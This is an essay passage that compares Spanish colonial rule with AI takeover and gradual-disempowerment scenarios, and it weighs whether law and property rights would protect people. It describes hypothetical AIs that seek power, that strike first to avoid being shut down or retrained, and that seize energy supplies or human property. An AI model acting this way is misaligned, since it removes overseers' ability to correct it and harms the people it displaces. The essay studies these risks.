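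Another commenter, citing Restall, thought Pongo was treating the natives as a single group. The commenter argued that the conquistadors left most native power structures in place in the first years. They did not speak the languages, so they worked through local elites and reused existing tribute and labor duties. Where the Aztecs had ruled, they simply replaced one empire with another. More direct control took a very long time to establish.

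Pongo accepted these facts but drew a different conclusion. A ruler who depends on people he can't talk to has only "low fidelity control". Pongo thought this would make the state more expensive to run, when administration already tends to use up most of what a state collects. The new ruler would also have trouble getting the state to do anything new, such as helping him conquer somewhere else.

The other commenter pointed out that Spain's government spent very little in the Americas, yet within a generation Spain had taken enough wealth from them to cause inflation in Europe. Kokotajlo added that if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in, there would be no empires. Pongo called this a good point, then asked why no empire had ever taken over the whole world.

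### Both claims against the record

The commenter who cited Restall was right about the towns, because the altepetl and the kurakas survived, but wrong about the empires, which did not. This mattered in places like Cuernavaca, which lost the fixed Aztec tribute schedule along with the Aztec collectors.

It is harder to say how long direct control took, because the answer depends on which official one looks at. *Structural Divergence of the Inca Imperial Network, 1400–1572 CE* (2026) uses a network model of the Inca and Spanish systems to estimate that Spain's real control of Peru had almost caught up with its legal claims by 1569, after 37 years. The paper attributes this to the spread of corregidores, parishes and tribute registers, and finds the sharpest change in 1542, the year of the New Laws. That date is hard to accept, because the encomenderos' revolt stopped the Crown from enforcing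 much of those laws, and Peru's rural districts had no corregidores until 1565. The cooperation of kurakas also remained essential for a century or more after 1569.

Pongo was right that control was imprecise. Some native governors took more than the rules allowed, and Cortés's lawyer accused Cuernavaca of hiding villages from the assessors. But Spanish rule was still profitable because the Spaniards paid so little of its cost. Native officials collected the tribute, and workers often had to bring their own food.

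Imprecise control had more effect on who received the money. Francisco de la Cruz estimated that around 1660 the Potosí mine owners were collecting almost twice as much from kurakas for missing workers as the king received from his share of the silver. Someone who looked only at the royal accounts might have agreed with Pongo.

The claim that such a state can't do anything new has less support. Only eight years after Tenochtitlan fell, the native town of Huejotzinco helped conquer more territory by equipping Guzmán's campaign in the west. Andean lords were sending men to Potosí within a few years of the first Spanish mines there. The lords could organize unfamiliar work quickly if the order came in a familiar form, such as a number of men or loads. The Duke of Palata's scheme, which made them collect fixed sums from named individuals, was unfamiliar in form and failed.

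### Gradual disempowerment: a takeover without a conqueror

Kokotajlo's scenarios contain an AI that seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI tries to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that governments and firms need people. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks cannot ignore them completely, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Their closest example is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and tends to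 be less responsive to its citizens.

If AI could do most of this work better or more cheaply, a firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments. Each manager or minister who handed over a task would have a good reason to do so. Parliament would still meet and politicians would still vote, but they would increasingly ask an AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the milder outcome, people would remain comfortable but lose most of their influence. In the worse one, they would struggle to obtain food and shelter in a rich economy that could run without them.

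| | Spanish rule | Kokotajlo's AI advisers | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who seeks power | Encomenderos and the Crown | One or more AI systems | Possibly nobody |
| What stays in place | Towns, native lords, turns of labor | The human side that takes the advice | Parliaments, courts, firms |
| Why people go along | Force, habit, rewards for lords | Following the advice helps them win | AI does the work better or more cheaply |

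The closest colonial parallel to gradual disempowerment is what happened to the Mexican lords who became governors. The town still had a governor who sent in the tribute, but as Zorita observed, the lords had unknowingly exchanged inherited power for an office that the viceroy could take away.

But these lords had already lost a war, and the Crown consciously wanted their revenue. The Spaniards also needed native workers throughout, whereas gradual disempowerment begins when the people in charge stop needing human workers.

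Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment." Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power, incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement is humanity losing its say in where civilization is going. A man drafted to Potosí suffered domination and often incapacitation. A town governor in 1570 might have lived well and run local affairs, but he had no say in what the empire did with his people's labor. The milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe mostly resembles the governor's position.

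*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, so a disruption can destroy control even if no AI takes charge. Something like this happened to the Inca storehouses, which decayed because nobody took over the system that had filled them.

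### Would the people in charge stay in charge?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has written about how people might use AI to stage coups, accepts that most people could lose influence once states no longer need their work. But he sees no reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies should lose theirs, provided their AI systems are honest and do what they ask. Those systems would warn them of the danger, and the leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. Davidson therefore expects either a small elite with enormous power or a takeover by AI systems that don't do what people want. He also thinks that handing decisions to a well-behaved AI could be good for people.

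Kulveit replied in the discussion that people with formal power often lose real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money, but today he has almost no say in either. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge to end up approving whatever the systems produce. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, his co-author David Duvenaud made a similar comparison with kings who became figureheads.

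Another participant objected that English kings had not lost their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. After the French beheaded Louis XVI, the remaining kings had good reason to give way. On this reading, the monarchy's decline is a precedent for violent takeover followed by surrender.

The native lords lost power first by force and then through administration. Cortés besieged the Aztec emperor's capital and later hanged him. After that, town rulers lost most of their remaining power through appointments, tax rolls and lawsuits, with comparatively little fighting. The Spanish case is therefore a good example for Kulveit and colleagues of how an office can lose its power while keeping its duties, but it does not show that this can happen to undefeated rulers.

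### The passive public

A more general criticism came in August 2026, when Jedlička argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios treat society as a passive audience. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, new laws and riots. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the film and television writers whose 2023 strike contested the use of AI. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, so there would be no single path to disempowerment.

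People may fight over AI before it becomes powerful. Jedlička calls this possibility a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and money depend on the technology, and a movement of people it has pushed out. Either side could win, and a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

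Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Jedlička. Their original paper discussed protest and revolution only to suggest that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might stop unrest before it mattered. An earlier post by Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, answers a related objection. People who study the economy often say that the state will fix the problem, and people who study the state say that culture will. He calls this a shell game, because all of these systems would be relying less on humans at the same time. This is a fair answer to someone who expects one institution to rescue another, but it doesn't address the possibility of a crowd breaking machines.

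Andean history supports Jedlička's account of resistance. People fled the Potosí labor draft, which helped shrink it to a fraction of its official size, and the kurakas divided over Túpac Amaru's revolt much as Jedlička imagines people dividing over AI. But the draft outlasted the revolt by thirty years. Resistance, much of it individual escape, changed the terms of Spanish rule many times without ending it.

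In a footnote, Jedlička mentions a possibility that counts against his argument. A sufficiently advanced AI that had learned what people know about social upheaval might, unlike any viceroy, be able to predict a revolt or start one for its own purposes.

### Knowing the institution from the inside

Kokotajlo listed ignorance among the handicaps the conquistadors overcame. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed, so an AI that knew little about the world might also be dangerous if it learned fast. Today's systems start with far more knowledge, because developers train them on huge quantities of human writing, including laws, manuals and histories of government. People already use them to draft contracts and analyze legal documents.

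The Spaniards took decades to learn how local institutions worked. They relied on interpreters at first, and more than thirty years after Tenochtitlan fell, the Crown was still asking what tribute Mexican towns had paid before the conquest. An AI system could skip most of these steps.

An AI system could not learn everything from documents, though. Palata's officials had a list of names but still needed the kurakas to find the people on it. Modern offices also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which rule the staff ignore and whose signature actually matters. A system trained only on published text would lack much of this knowledge, but one that answered an office's letters and kept its files for several years might learn a good deal of it.

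An AI in that position would be more like a kuraka than an encomendero, because the Crown could dismiss the kurakas but for a long time could not do without them. Suppose a city uses an AI to process building permits. At first experienced staff check its decisions, but they retire, the city hires fewer replacements, and after ten years nobody can handle the applications without it. The city council can still switch it off, but construction would stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as keeping legal authority while losing a workable alternative, and recommends backup systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions.

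Relying on an adviser does not by itself mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, treats deference as a problem only when it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgments and actions that are not really their own. A council that follows good advice on permits loses very little power if it can still recognize bad advice, but it may lose that ability after ten years without experienced staff.

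Better knowledge would remove one cause of indirect rule and so might shorten it. The study of armed groups in eastern Congo found that rulers work through local chiefs when they lack information or legitimacy, and the Spaniards also lacked staff. AI could help with staffing, because a company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power. Whether it could help with legitimacy is more doubtful, because people might refuse an order from a machine that they would obey from a mayor. The colonial dates also suggest that information was not enough to end indirect rule, since the Crown had detailed tribute rolls in Mexico by the 1570s and went on using native governors long afterwards.

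Better information can make an intermediary more worth keeping. In the earlier example of a valley that owes a hundred sacks of maize, the lord collects a hundred and twenty and keeps the difference. A conqueror who doesn't know this may eventually want his own collectors, but one who does can leave the lord in his post, demand all hundred and twenty and save the collectors' wages. The Crown moved in this direction in Mexico after 1550, when it counted taxpayers and set the lords' shares in some places. An AI that understood an office from the start might therefore leave its officials where they were. Those officials could lose the freedom to make their own decisions much sooner than their jobs, whereas the lords kept that freedom for decades under the Spaniards.

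## Would law and property protect people from AI as they protected native nobles?

If AI systems came to run offices and companies, people might still own houses, land and shares. Several writers think this ownership could protect them. They argue that AIs would need contracts and property to deal with one another, and so would have little reason to abolish the law that provides both. One of these writers cites the Moctezumas, who became nobles under Spanish law.

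### Three arguments from law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that law matters more than robots' values or limits on their power. Most of his students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and short-lived. Experts at a workshop would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point. He reasoned that people choosing a country to move to look for a place where others will trade with them and won't rob them, rather than studying how its residents answer questions about their values.

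Hanson wrote that people should want robots as trading partners while robots are not vastly more capable than they are. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like retirees abroad, with savings but few skills that anyone wants to buy. In his view, people would be safe if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. In a follow-up, *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he added that robots who gained power gradually under such a law would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate everyone over 100.

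Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think people would have to change the law before it could protect them from AI. Today a company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it if the AI's goals differ from the company's. An AI that could plan would expect this and have a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to shut it down sooner. They model the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

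| Payoffs (humans, AIs) | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A promise not to attack is worth little, because an attacker who won would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. In their model, every completed bargain earns each side 3 points, so 1,667 bargains earn each side 5,001 points, just over the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

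The result depends on how much both sides care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. With these payoffs, that holds only if the discount stays below 0.06 percent a round. If each round counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of bargains is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, which is less than attacking yields. A one-in-a-thousand chance each round that the other side will strike first has much the same effect. The payoffs are only illustrative, but peace in this model requires a good deal of patience and trust.

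The protection of law and property also depends on people having something to trade. AIs might at first want to buy resources that people own. Once AIs had bought them, Salib and Goldstein concede, people would be protected only if their labor was still worth something. They think it could be, even if AIs did every job better. They give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees by doing so, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers and save its chips for work it cared about more. But if it was short of energy, which people also need to live, hiring them would be a waste, and Salib and Goldstein expect the AI would seize the power supply and let people starve.

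Rights for AIs would also take some control away from people. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. Some experts fear that such rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to address that fear by keeping the off-switch and adding due process. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their workings private.

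Guive Assadi's version of the argument doesn't depend on human labor. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models, so his employer gains from AI development. *The case for AI property rights* argues that people could live entirely on income from what they own and still be safe. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. An AI with savings would have the same reason not to rob people.

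His evidence for the damage comes largely from Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned grain. Industrial output fell by 80 percent, but Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't account for the whole decline.

| | Hanson | Salib and Goldstein | Assadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AIs need human labor? | At first, but not later | Yes, for lasting safety | No |
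| Why would AIs respect human property? | They use the same law among themselves | Trade with people pays better than fighting them | Each AI fears being next |
| What would break the arrangement? | AIs that rise suddenly or outside the law | Human work loses its value to AIs | One AI, or a tight group, that needs nobody else |

### The conquest as a precedent for keeping property

Kokotajlo cites the conquest as a warning, but Assadi finds some comfort in it. He defended that reading to Daniel Filan in a 2026 podcast episode, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, arguing that conquerors rarely took everything. He said that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles "just to make it easier to run the place", and that Tlaxcala kept some of its lands.

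That is broadly true of the people he names, but most native nobles lost land, and commoners had to pay a Spanish master as well as their own lord. People can keep some of their rights and still lose a great deal. For example, a man from an Andean village subject to the labor draft still had a right to his field during the year he spent hauling ore at Potosí.

The reason Assadi gives, that nobles made the country easier to run, also held only for a time. Hereditary lords in Mexico lost power once elected commoners could get the tribute collected. The Moctezumas in Spain are a better example for Assadi, though they were only one family with a famous name. They kept their rank long after the Crown had stopped needing them to govern anyone. They had joined an aristocracy whose other members also lived on inherited rights and would probably have objected if the king had started canceling such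 rights.

Assadi also cites some Indian princes who kept their lands throughout British rule, until 1948. He told Filan that the Mongols meant to kill the people of China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The main exception is Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed the native population in the nineteenth century. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and to the lack of a shared legal system or a native government to negotiate with.

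The same cases also divide by what the conquerors wanted. The Spaniards in Mexico, the Mongols in China and the British in India lived on what the conquered people produced. The British in Tasmania wanted land for sheep and had little use for the people already on it. There are too few cases to separate this explanation from Assadi's. But Yelü Chucai's argument that live farmers pay taxes would not have saved people who produced nothing.

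The Cherokees are harder to fit into Assadi's account. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. In the 1830s the United States took their land anyway and sent them west. Assadi calls this irrational because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American offers. He may be right, but the treaties still didn't protect the Cherokees. He also grants that Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which pressed tribes to give up most of their land in exchange for farming tools and training, made economic sense for the United States. So even a conqueror that is rational by Assadi's standards might take most of what people have.

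### Would every AI fear being next?

Filan doubted that AIs would see themselves in the humans' position. Property is useful because it gets productive people to work and invest. If people produced nothing, AIs could end their property rights and keep those of everyone who still did useful work, so a working AI would have no reason to fear losing its own.

Assadi replied that no AI would stay useful forever. Suppose there are three grades of AI, and the two better ones propose to rob the humans because humans are obsolete. The weakest AIs know that newer models will one day make them obsolete too. They will then be living on their savings, as the humans already are, so they have a reason to oppose the robbery.

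This protection works only if AIs expect progress to continue. Filan asked about a group of AIs that nothing could surpass. Assadi thought that weaker AIs might still become afraid and refuse to work for them at the old wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves, which Americans who conquered Alaska could not do. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first. Both agreed that nobody yet knows how easy that would be.

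Filan also pointed out that people take land from animals and eat many of them without worrying that something stronger will later treat people the same way. Assadi answered that nobody can explain a bargain to an ant, whereas AIs can talk to people. He gave the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach, who may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Filan found this less convincing for pigs, which have some sense of not wanting to die. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about stronger successors, while AIs will know about theirs from the start.

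Spanish America suggests that the fear of being next may not protect people's property from AI. Spaniards took a great deal of native land and still farmed and invested. A settler could watch a native lord lose his fields without expecting to lose his own, because both knew that Spaniards were treated differently. The encomenderos likewise had little reason to think they would be next when they divided the old lordships. The Crown later took back most of the encomiendas around Mexico City, but that prospect had not made the encomenderos protect anyone else.

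Assadi doubts that the line between AIs and people will be so clear. He expects many kinds of AI to work alongside people in mixed organizations, and sees no reason why all the AIs would take the same side in any conflict. He thinks denying AIs rights would help create such a division by giving them all the same grievance.

Even so, one AI might seize human property and make further seizures more likely. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of doing this. With a hundred AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure is about 39 percent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but hoped that AIs would police one another to protect the system.

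Filan also objected that a company would have little reason to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi thinks companies would learn to train AIs that chose to pay them back, so property rights would reward progress on alignment, the problem of getting AIs to want what people want. Filan replied that anyone who could do that could probably make AIs safe without giving them property. Assadi agreed that his plan would have little point if such control lasted forever. But he expects later AIs to drift away from the values of the first ones, and wants property law to be in place by then.

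He himself puts the risk of extinction or enslavement fairly high, at roughly 5 to 10 percent if people follow his advice and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of that risk comes from the chance that one AI, or a well-coordinated group of AIs, could improve so fast that it no longer needed the rest of the economy.

### Richer owners with less power

Owners can lose power without anyone breaking the law. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares people at the start of an AI economy with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within a century or two they became minor figures, in many countries without violence. Much of the new wealth came from factories and railways and went to newcomers. Landowners could not easily buy a share of everything that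 was about to grow, and they knew much less about a factory's prospects than the person who wanted to build it.

Millidge argues that even small losses in each round of growth would eventually erode the old owners' share of the economy. If they capture 99 percent of the value in each round, their share falls to about half after 69 rounds. He thinks they would probably capture less than 50 percent, which would leave them with under 1 percent after seven rounds. This calculation assumes that each round adds far more wealth than existed before, so it applies only to an extremely fast-growing economy. The owners might still live very well. If they went from owning all of an economy worth 100 to owning 1 percent of one worth 100,000, they would be ten times richer but have almost no say in how it runs.

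Owners might lose control even sooner. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and Millidge expects AI managers to widen that gap. The owners would formally remain in charge, much like the officials in accounts of gradual disempowerment. Millidge wants to prevent AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control, which are largely the AIs that Assadi wants to bring into the property system.

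One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this average counts only families that stayed noble, and most did not. A better objection was that people with well-aligned AIs could keep most of their capital. They would be like aristocrats who also owned a share of the industrialists and workers, all of them devoted to making the aristocrats richer. If that is right, the outcome depends mainly on alignment and less on property law.

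Even if the law still protected property, many people would have little of it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects full automation to make inequality extreme unless governments tax capital heavily worldwide or the rich become unusually generous. As an example of unequal access to investments, he notes that the sultan of Oman could invest in the AI company xAI when an ordinary American retirement account could not. Native commoners had no noble title to plead in a Spanish court, and a right to keep one's shares would be of just as little use to people who lost their wages and owned few or no shares.

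### If nobody needs human labor

The Spaniards needed native labor throughout their rule. That need was the reason for the labor drafts and the tribute, but it also gave native people bargaining power. Communities kept land in return for their work, and estate owners sheltered people who fled the Potosí draft.

An AI that had no use for human labor would have less reason to exploit people, but also less reason to keep them alive and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about human rulers. So does *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which adds that machines would make those already in power harder to remove.

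The Spaniards took gold as soon as they could, because it was worth as much without its owner, but they usually left a town's lord in place, because the town was worth little to them unless its people obeyed somebody. Much of what people own today is more like gold, because a capable AI could use land, power stations and data centers without the owner's help. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests, as a rough test, that theft would benefit an AI only if it could replace the human immediately and use the property so much better that the gain outweighed the drawbacks of stealing it.

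The nineteenth-century Andes show what can happen when a government stops needing the people it has taxed. In Peru, estates spread onto peasants' land in the decades after the government replaced the natives' tax with money from guano. The case is an imperfect test, because Peru had stopped recognizing communal land well before the guano boom and the estates still wanted workers. But in Bolivia, the villagers of northern Potosí insisted on paying the old tax to protect their land, so they seem to have trusted their usefulness to the state more than its laws.

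Property rights also depend on someone willing to enforce them. An AI that controlled the police and the land registry, or could defeat them, would not have to honor anybody's deed. A group of AIs might respect one another's property but not people's. AIs could also acquire property legally by persuading people to sign it away.

The case for relying on law is strongest if AI develops gradually, because AIs would then be joining a system that people had built. Native lords had to plead under a foreign law that did not fit their own ideas of property, before judges who answered to the conqueror. AIs, by contrast, would start out under human contracts, and their savings could spend years in the same banks and companies as everyone else's. To rob only the humans later, they would have to work out which part of each company belonged to people and take it without alarming its other owners and lenders,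 whereas the Spaniards could seize a native lord's fields without either difficulty.

AIs might not need to take all human property at once. Spanish officials cut native nobles' incomes by putting their tenants on the tribute roll, without abolishing anyone's title to the land. A government run mostly by AIs could raise taxes on human property a little each year, and no AI would have reason to think its own property was next. Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax away foreigners' property, even though foreigners often cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the gains from dealing with them. That incentive would not protect people who had nothing left to sell.
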